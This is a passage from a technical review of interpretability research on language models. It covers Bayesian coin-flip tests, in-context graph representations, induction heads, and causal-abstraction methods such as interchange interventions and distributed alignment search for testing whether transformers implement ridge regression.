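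### Coin flips since the martingale test

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, separated a model's prior from its updates. Before seeing any flips, every model they tested favored heads. Models without instruction tuning kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including flips in the prompt improved predictions more than stating the bias did. Three flips improved them considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

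They then gave the models 100 flips, the first 50 with a 75 percent chance of heads and the last 50 with a 25 percent chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating fitted the models' predictions only roughly. A version that discounts old evidence fitted almost perfectly in some cases. It keeps a count $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails, predicts heads with probability $a/(a+b)$, and multiplies both counts by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 before adding each new flip.

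This rule passes the martingale test without being exchangeable. With $\gamma=0.5$ and starting counts of 1, heads followed by tails gives a prediction of 0.375, while tails followed by heads gives 0.625. Yet simulating further flips from either prediction leaves the average prediction unchanged. The discounting would show up instead in the check on uncertainty. With $\gamma=0.9$, the rule effectively uses only about 10 flips, so its uncertainty stops shrinking however many it is given. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most deviations come from poor priors, not from faulty updates. Discounting is a kind of faulty update if the coin is fixed, but it is reasonable for someone who thinks the coin might change, as it did in this experiment.

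Tests from 2026 vary the design in ways that bear on these ambiguities:

- *BayesBench* (2026) describes the coin in several ways, including as fair and as having an unknown bias. Ten heads in a row should leave the prediction at 0.5 in the fair case and raise it to about 0.92 in the other, given a uniform prior.
- *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates a prediction from the weight of evidence behind it by adding 8, 16 or 32 new flips. With a uniform prior, 5 heads in 8 flips and 59 heads in 98 flips both give 0.6. After another 4 heads in 16 flips, the predictions become 0.38 and 0.55.
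- *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own successive answers to a question.
- *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks basic coherence on forecasting questions. A model that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation would lose money for certain if it bet at those odds.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates became less correlated with Bayesian updates as multi-step games went on. This held both for beliefs the models stated and for beliefs the researchers decoded from activations.

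### Walking on a graph

Researchers have also looked for evidence that a prompt changes a language model's internal representations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as apple, bird and car, at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited on a long random walk between neighbors on the grid. After enough context, the model put most of its probability on valid neighbors of the current word.

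The activations changed as well. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. When the words were arranged on a ring instead, the plot showed a ring. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle still appeared along the two main directions, and the new ring appeared along the next two.

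Park and colleagues measured the match with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighboring words:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbors and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They propose that the model implicitly minimizes this energy, much as other researchers have proposed that it runs gradient descent, and they prove that representations that minimize it, without collapsing to a point, show the graph along their main directions.

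To rule out simple copying, they calculated how accurate a model would be if it answered perfectly whenever the current word had already appeared at least once, or at least twice. Neither curve matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then quickly. But this test rules out only copying that becomes perfect after one or two occurrences. A copying mechanism that has to overcome the model's usual expectations about words could also improve slowly at first.

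They also shifted the activation of the last word toward the average activation of another word, changing only the two main directions. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbor of the new word 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without the change. On the grid, the figures were 57 and 17 percent, so these directions affect the output. But shifting an activation toward "car" may simply make later layers treat the current word as "car" and copy whatever followed "car" earlier.

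### Induction heads and neighbor mixing

This kind of copying requires two types of attention head working in sequence. For example, the model might have to predict the next word in the walk "apple bird apple car apple bird milk bird apple".

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it and writes that word's identity into the residual stream. The positions holding the first "bird", "car" and the second "bird" now also carry the information that "apple" came before them.
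2. An induction head in a later layer uses the current word, "apple", as its query vector. Its key vectors encode the preceding word that the first head recorded, so the query matches the three positions that followed an "apple".
3. The head's value vectors carry the words at those positions. With equal attention on the three matches, "bird" receives two thirds of the weight and "car" one third, and the model's scores for both words go up.

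Every word this procedure retrieves is a neighbor of the current word, because the walk only moves between neighbors. Copying can therefore give high accuracy without any representation of the grid. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, describe two blog posts that explain the graph results this way.

One of these replies reproduced the experiment in Llama-3.1-8B and then zeroed the outputs of selected heads. Removing the strongest induction heads sharply lowered accuracy, though accuracy still improved with context. Removing the strongest previous-token heads also lowered accuracy and stopped it from improving with context. Removing 32 random heads had little effect. The activations still formed a grid without the 32 strongest induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads. The model can therefore predict poorly while the grid is intact, which counts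 against the idea that the grid produces the predictions.

Previous-token heads can also explain where the grid comes from. In a walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbors, so a head that adds the previous word's representation to the current one mixes the representations of neighboring words. The reply simulated this by giving each of 16 words a random vector. The grid appeared in a plot after adding to each word's vector, just once, the average of its neighbors' vectors.

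On a ring of 16 words, any set of vectors is a sum of waves around the ring, and the mixing step multiplies a wave with $m$ cycles by $1+\cos(2\pi m/16)$. The two one-cycle waves grow by a factor of 1.92, while the wave that alternates between neighbors vanishes. The one-cycle waves then dominate the variation, and plotting them against each other gives a circle. The step also lowers the Dirichlet energy relative to the overall variation, without explicitly minimizing it.

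Mixing does not fully explain the grid. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, and Park and colleagues averaged over a fixed-length window at every context length. If mixing alone made the grid, the grid should be clear after about 50 tokens, but it sharpens over a much longer context.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that models often cannot use the grid even when their activations represent it. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B reliably predicted valid neighbors when the walk was part of their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new response, although their activations reflected the graph equally well in both cases. An induction account predicts this failure because the token just before the answer is then a formatting marker, which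 gives an induction head no graph word to match.

In a harder task, the model had to infer a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" from a few examples and apply it to another word. On the four-by-four grid, the models reached about 40 percent accuracy. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 percent, so these models could learn the rule but could not get the coordinates from their own activations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

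### Belief or copying?

Testing a model on transitions that never appear in its context can help distinguish copying from knowledge of the graph. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Each position on a hidden grid had four related words, and the walk showed one of them at random on each visit. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighboring positions out of the context. The model still scored the missing neighbors above words from other positions, though less clearly than pairs it had seen. Copying exact pairs cannot produce this result, but an induction head that matches similar words could, because the four words at each position came from one category, such as animals or food.

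Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks from two graphs over 16 words, one a grid and the other a ring, and ran three kinds of experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that induction circuits operate in parallel with inference about the graph.

Their behavioral evidence comes from a Bayesian model of the accuracy curves, in which the prior penalizes graphs with longer descriptions. Listing the grid's 24 edges takes 96 bits, and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. The fitted penalty was positive, meaning that the language model needed more context for the grid, and they argue that induction heads would show no such difference. But the description length is four bits per edge, and the number of edges also determines how often each transition occurs. In 960 steps, each directed transition appears about 20 times on the grid and 30 times on the ring. A copying mechanism that improves with repetition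 would therefore also learn the ring first. With only two graphs, the fit cannot separate these explanations.

They also found both graphs in the activations, in perpendicular directions, when the context mixed the walks equally, and argue that copying would produce a single blend of the two. Principal components are always perpendicular, however, so the perpendicularity is uninformative. In their ring experiment, the normalized Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the geometry forms, rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens.

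The interventions are more informative. The researchers used 200 pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, with both prompts in a pair ending on the same word. They replaced the final position's activation in one run with that from the other, then measured how far the model's preference shifted from the word's neighbors in one graph to its neighbors in the other. An effect of 1 means a complete switch.

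| Layer | Effect on the preference | Score contrast for neighbors whose edge was absent from the patched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the model does more than replay transitions, because in late layers the patch favored neighbors that the patched prompt had never shown. But the donor prompt was a long walk on the other graph and had probably shown those transitions many times. Induction heads could have retrieved them in the donor run, and the patch would then have transferred the result. A complete switch near the output is unsurprising, because the activation there largely encodes the next word.

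Steering gives better evidence for a general signal. The researchers subtracted the average activation on ring walks from the average on grid walks and added five times the difference to the activations for new ring prompts. This recovered 45 percent of the shift toward the grid, while a random vector of the same length recovered 2 percent and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered none. Because a single direction works across prompts, it is more than a stored transition. But steering had much less effect on neighbors that had not appeared in the context, where inference about the whole graph should help most. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the model has a signal for which graph is in use than that it has a map of the graph.

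### Copying as Bayesian counting

Copying can carry out the part of Bayesian inference that summarizes the evidence. For a simple Markov source like the one Feder and Urbanke describe, the posterior depends on the context only through counts of which word followed which. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses this property, called Markov exchangeability, to describe an idealized language model. An induction head collects these word-pair counts for the current word.

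In the apple example, the counts are 2 for "bird" and 1 for "car". Copying at random from past successors gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which is the limit of the Bayesian prediction as the prior's weight shrinks to zero. A uniform prior over 16 words instead adds one to each count, giving 3/19 for "bird", 2/19 for "car" and 1/19 for each other word. Copying also passes the martingale test. After three flips with two heads, a predictor that copies a random past flip gives heads a probability of 2/3. A simulated flip raises this to 3/4 if it is heads and lowers it to 1/2 if it is tails, so the expected value is still 2/3.

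Attention alone does not quite produce these probabilities, because the network passes its scores through a final softmax. If the scores were the copied frequencies times a constant $c$, the odds of "bird" over "car" would be $e^{c/3}$, and $c$ would have to be 2.08 to give the correct odds of 2. For frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, $c$ would have to be 2.75 to give the correct odds of 9. No single constant works, so later layers would have to convert frequencies into something like their logarithms. This is consistent with the roles that Feder and Urbanke suggest for attention and feed-forward layers.

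With a prior over grids, copying is no longer the Bayesian answer. If someone knows that the words lie on a grid, seeing "bird apple" shows that "apple bird" is also possible, and the other transitions can reveal that "car" is next to "apple" even if the walk never moved between them. A Bayesian would then expect that move, while plain copying gives it no probability. A clean experiment would keep some edges out of every context, including the donor context in a patching test, and use unrelated words so that the model cannot predict the missing moves by matching meanings.

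## How to test a Bayesian or ridge hypothesis inside a network

Several of the interventions described so far showed that an activation matters, but not which algorithm it belongs to. Causal abstraction tests for a specific algorithm by first working out what effect each intervention should have if the network implements it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables affects the output in the same way as changing the matching part of the network.

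### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, which sets one variable to the value it has on another input. In the running example, the context inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have outputs 1 and 3, the ridge penalty is 1 and the query is $(2,1)$. Suppose we hypothesize that the network computes the ridge weights $\hat w=(1,1)$, stores them and multiplies them by the query to get 3. The test takes five steps.

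1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables. Here the context determines $\hat w$, and the output is $\hat w\cdot x_\star$.
2. Propose where the network holds each variable, for example along certain directions of the residual stream after a middle layer.
3. Choose a base input, here the running example, and a donor input on which the variable differs. The donor context $(0,1)\to 0$, $(1,0)\to 4$ has ridge weights $(2,0)$.
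4. Run the algorithm on the base input with the donor's weights. It predicts $2\cdot2+0\cdot1=4$.
5. Run the network on the donor, copy its activation along the proposed directions into the base run, and compare the output with 4.

Ordinary activation patching would show only that the output changed. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should change from 3 to 4, and the same replacement should change the prediction for the query $(3,-1)$ from 2 to 6. Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs. For tasks with discrete answers, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For regression, a natural score is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the algorithm's.

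The choice of pairs determines how demanding the test is. For the query $(1,1)$, both weight vectors predict 2, so a swap that did nothing would count as a success. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) avoids this by using only pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the original. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) uses base and donor contexts that differ in only one of three hidden task variables, so the swap tests that variable alone.

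*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that a score is an average over a chosen distribution of swaps, so changing the distribution changes the claim. Donors whose weights barely differ from the base's would make almost any ridge account look good. By the paper's formula, 738 independent swaps are enough to estimate an accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, if researchers fix the number in advance. The formula does not cover checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it looks favorable.

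An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) swaps every pair of inputs in both directions and links two inputs only if both swaps succeed. The resulting clusters identify the inputs on which the algorithm describes the network. For ridge regression, they might separate contexts near the training range from those with larger outputs, on which several trained transformers failed.

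### Finding the directions to swap

A network can spread a variable across several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold $w_1+s$ and $w_1-s$, where $s$ is an unrelated quantity. The base input has $w_1=1$ and $s=0.5$, so the neurons hold 1.5 and 0.5. The donor input has $w_1=2$ and $s=-1$, so they hold 1 and 3. Copying only the first neuron from the donor gives 1 and 0.5, which encodes $w_1=0.75$. Copying the neurons' sum from the donor and keeping the base's difference gives 2.5 and 1.5, which encodes the donor's $w_1$ and leaves $s$ unchanged.

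Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by gradient descent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. If the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of $R$ span the proposed subspace, the swap is

$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+RR^\top(h_{\text{donor}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

The search adjusts $R$ until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. For the ridge hypothesis, a suitable loss is

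$$\mathbb E\bigl[\bigl(f(x_\star;h')-\hat w_{\text{donor}}\cdot x_\star\bigr)^2\bigr],$$

where $f(x_\star;h')$ is the network's prediction when it continues from $h'$. The weights of the network stay frozen, as does the algorithm. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, DAS is activation patching in a transformed basis.

A linear code for eight arbitrary ridge weights needs at least eight directions, so a successful swap of only three would contradict the hypothesis. Swapping the whole activation would transfer everything the donor's activation contains. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to also learn the size of the subspace.

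Swapping a large subspace can still fail to produce the predicted answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the extended method to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. The search selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream. Swapping them produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6 percent of 64 held-out pairs in one version of the model and 12.5 percent in another. The sample is small but large enough to rule out a reliable swap.

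*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is. A constructive causal abstraction also requires dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for whatever is left over, and specifying how to read each algorithm variable's value from its block. The ridge claim needs this stronger form because it is a claim that the network keeps the weights somewhere and later uses them.

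### Swaps that separate the ridge algorithms

Replacing the weights $(1,1)$ with $(2,0)$ shows whether a network uses stored weights, but not which method produced them. The table lists predictions for the query $(2,1)$ under the four textbook algorithms, and a dash means the algorithm has no such variable. The first two rows use the donor from the five steps. The third uses a donor whose first example, $(1,0)\to4$, gives ridge weights $(2,0)$ on its own.

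| Swap | Weight space | Example space | One at a time | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$ | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Example coefficients, $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$ | – | 6 | – | – |
| Weights stored after the first example, $(0.5,0)$ to $(2,0)$ | 3 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Weights two gradient steps before the end, to $(2,0)$ | – | – | – | 3.2 |

The example-space method combines the donor's coefficients with the base context's inputs. The new coefficient of 2 multiplies the second example's similarity to the query, which is 3, giving 6. This swap also changes the predictions for every other query, as if the weights had become $(2,2)$. Transfer to new queries is therefore not enough to show that a network stores weights, and the predicted values must match too.

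The donor must also have different inputs from the base. If it had the same inputs, with outputs of 4 and 2, its weights and its example coefficients would both be $(2,0)$, and swapping either variable would give 4.

The one-at-a-time method updates its running weights when the second example arrives. It starts from $(2,0)$, has an error of $3-2=1$, moves to $(2.2,0.4)$ and predicts 4.8. A weight-space solver does not build on the weights for the first example alone, so its prediction stays at 3.

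Gradient descent would correct the swapped weights in its remaining steps. With a step size of 0.4, the prediction should be 4 if the swap comes after the last step, 2.8 with one step left and 3.2 with two. Moving the swap to earlier layers should bring the prediction back toward 3. A closed-form solver would have no weights to swap in its early layers, and a swap in any layer after it computes the solution would give 4. The attention version of gradient descent stores errors and a running prediction instead of $w$, so testing it requires swapping those quantities.

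The design can also distinguish ridge regression from full Bayesian prediction if the network outputs a distribution. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a penalty of 1, the variance of the Bayesian prediction is

$$\sigma^2\bigl(1+x_\star^\top(X^\top X+I)^{-1}x_\star\bigr),$$

which is $2.4\sigma^2$ for the base context and $3.5\sigma^2$ for the donor. Swapping only the weights should move the mean to 4 and leave the variance at $2.4\sigma^2$. Swapping everything the posterior contains should change both.

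If researchers copied the activations at all context positions in an early layer, the network would effectively receive the donor's examples. Any accurate ridge predictor would then output 4 and pass the test, whatever algorithm it used. The swap has to replace the stored weights without also transferring the examples.

### The closest experiments

No published study appears to have run this set of swaps on a trained transformer. Yan and colleagues came closest, with a 16-layer network trained on three linear rules in six dimensions. They replaced the part of the activation in the span of the three task vectors with a random mixture of those vectors and left the rest unchanged. The root-mean-square gap between the network's output and the prediction for that mixture fell from 2.8 to 1.1, a reduction of about 85 percent in squared error.

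This experiment swaps probabilities over known rules, so the result supports a mechanism for the memorizing predictor. Predictions based on the single most probable task fitted the targets well only when one task dominated the mixture, so the network seems to average the rules, as the Bayesian formula requires.

The evidence on ridge-like prediction is less complete. Yan and colleagues also trained networks on three common rules and many rare ones, then tested them on new rules. Removing the task-vector subspace erased 84 percent of the context's contribution on common rules and did no harm on new ones. Interfering with a second subspace, perpendicular to the first, erased 85 percent of the contribution on new rules and 3 percent on common ones. So the network needs this second subspace for ridge-like prediction. Yan and colleagues report that it linearly encodes statistics of the context,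 but their intervention removed the subspace's contents instead of replacing them with another context's. The intervention also subtracted more than the whole component, so some of the damage may come from unusual activations.

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer transformers on regression prompts. They saved an activation from a context without a query and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The activation cannot contain the answer to a query that was missing from the original context, so it must carry information about the rule. The transfer depended on the input format and often became less clear in deeper networks.

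A transplanted activation can produce the expected predictions without being a weight vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that it acts as a single synthetic example, and reports as evidence that language models failed when a task vector had to carry a mapping that one example cannot specify. In regression with a single output, however, one example can encode any weight vector. For example, $(1,0)\to4$ alone gives the ridge weights $(2,0)$. Leaving the base examples in place would distinguish the two explanations, because a network that replaces its weights would predict 4, while one that treats the activation as a third example would predict 4.29.

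### Controls

A successful swap means little unless other swaps fail. The ridge test needs at least the following controls.

- Random directions should not work. In a network that Yan and colleagues trained on Markov chains, steering reduced the divergence from the target prediction from 0.23 to 0.06 nats, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.22. The comparison is fair only if the random directions vary as much as the selected ones.
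- The right subspace with the wrong coordinates should fail too. In the same network, assigning all three task vectors to the wrong tasks left a divergence of 0.20. For ridge weights, the equivalent is to swap the two coefficients and check that the prediction changes accordingly.
- An untrained network should fail when researchers repeat the whole search on it, including the training of $R$.
- The test pairs should contain contexts, queries and weights that the search never used. For example, the search could use only weights with a positive first coefficient and the test only weights with a negative one.
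- The result should recur across training runs, unlike the predicted scaling factor in most of Hagiwara's networks.

A positive control is also useful, because a test that no network can pass is uninformative. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains transformers to output the regression weights themselves instead of an answer to a query, so these networks have to form the weights. If DAS cannot find the weights in them, its failure on an ordinary network would not count against the hypothesis.

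A swap tests only sufficiency, so researchers must test necessity separately by replacing the subspace's contents with the average over many contexts. With a prior centered on zero, the average weights are close to $(0,0)$, so a network that relies only on these weights should predict about 0 for every query. If it still predicts 3, it has another way to compute the answer.

A correct hypothesis can fail the sufficiency test if the network holds redundant copies of the patched information, because patching one copy leaves the others unchanged. This may have happened when Cheng and Zhang patched a single token. Akyürek and colleagues could read the regression weights at several output positions in the networks they probed, so the ridge swap may have to cover all of those positions at once.

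### Objections to the method, and replies

Sutter and colleagues proved that flexible mappings can align almost any algorithm with a network, assuming that every layer preserves all the information in the input. Under that assumption, a flexible mapping can recover the whole context from an activation, compute the ridge solution itself, and write back an activation that makes the network output the answer ridge regression predicts.

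The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, so testing on held-out pairs is an important part of the reply. They also found that simpler mappings succeeded as training progressed. On the sentence-completion task, linear mappings came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. How flexible a mapping must be is therefore also informative.

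Searching only for linear mappings is a practical compromise, but the probes of Akyürek and colleagues suggest that some networks encode regression weights non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks do have such variables.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to keep mappings simple. They prove that if two networks have the same output scores, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. But the theorem assumes that the output scores depend on every direction of the final activation. This assumption fails for a regression network with one output number and a hidden size larger than one, so the theorem gives little support for linear mappings in the ridge test.

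Swapping activations along a linear direction can also mislead. Suppose one neuron tracks a variable but does not affect the output, and another affects the output but is always 0 in normal operation. Their activations are $(-1,0)$ on the base input and $(1,0)$ on the donor. A swap along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ produces $(0,1)$, which activates the second neuron and changes the output, although that neuron carries no information about the variable in normal operation. Copying either neuron's donor value alone would not change the output. Researchers who find a working direction should therefore split it into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, and test each separately.

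*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) discusses work by Makelov and colleagues on such illusions. Patching the direction that seemed to encode a feature changed behavior as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed some of these critiques. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can connect unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Its more flexible linear mappings increased this risk, while rotations missed meaningful representations on harder tasks.

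Lin and Liu argue that a successful intervention supports a causal claim only under assumptions that researchers should state. None of the ten papers on network internals they checked had a section devoted to such assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers gave the same result, though its coders worked from titles and abstracts. For the ridge test, the assumptions would include that the swap keeps the activation within the range the network normally produces, that it does not switch on a dormant pathway, and that the search found a real alignment instead of a statistical accident. Researchers can check the range assumption by comparing swapped activations with ordinary ones.

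Passing the test also leaves several possible explanations. Sun and Toneva call alignment with an algorithm necessary but not sufficient. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest reporting all the hypotheses that the available interventions cannot tell apart. After the finished-weights swap succeeds, these still include the weight-space method, the one-at-a-time method and gradient descent. Swapping the weights stored after the first example can then identify the one-at-a-time method, and swaps at several layers can distinguish the other two.

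### When a functional account is enough

These experiments take a lot of work and are not always needed. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers on prompts like those already tested can use the ridge formula and check its predictions against those answers. Knowing which exact ridge algorithm the network runs would not improve the predictions.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar position, pragmatic interpretability, which favors progress on measurable goals over explanations of a model's internals. They accept that such work can be useful, but argue that causal analysis helps specify when its successes will carry over to new conditions. A researcher who knows only that a ridge formula fits a transformer's outputs on ordinary prompts cannot tell whether the transformer will fail when the outputs are ten times larger, or which activation to change to edit the rule it inferred.
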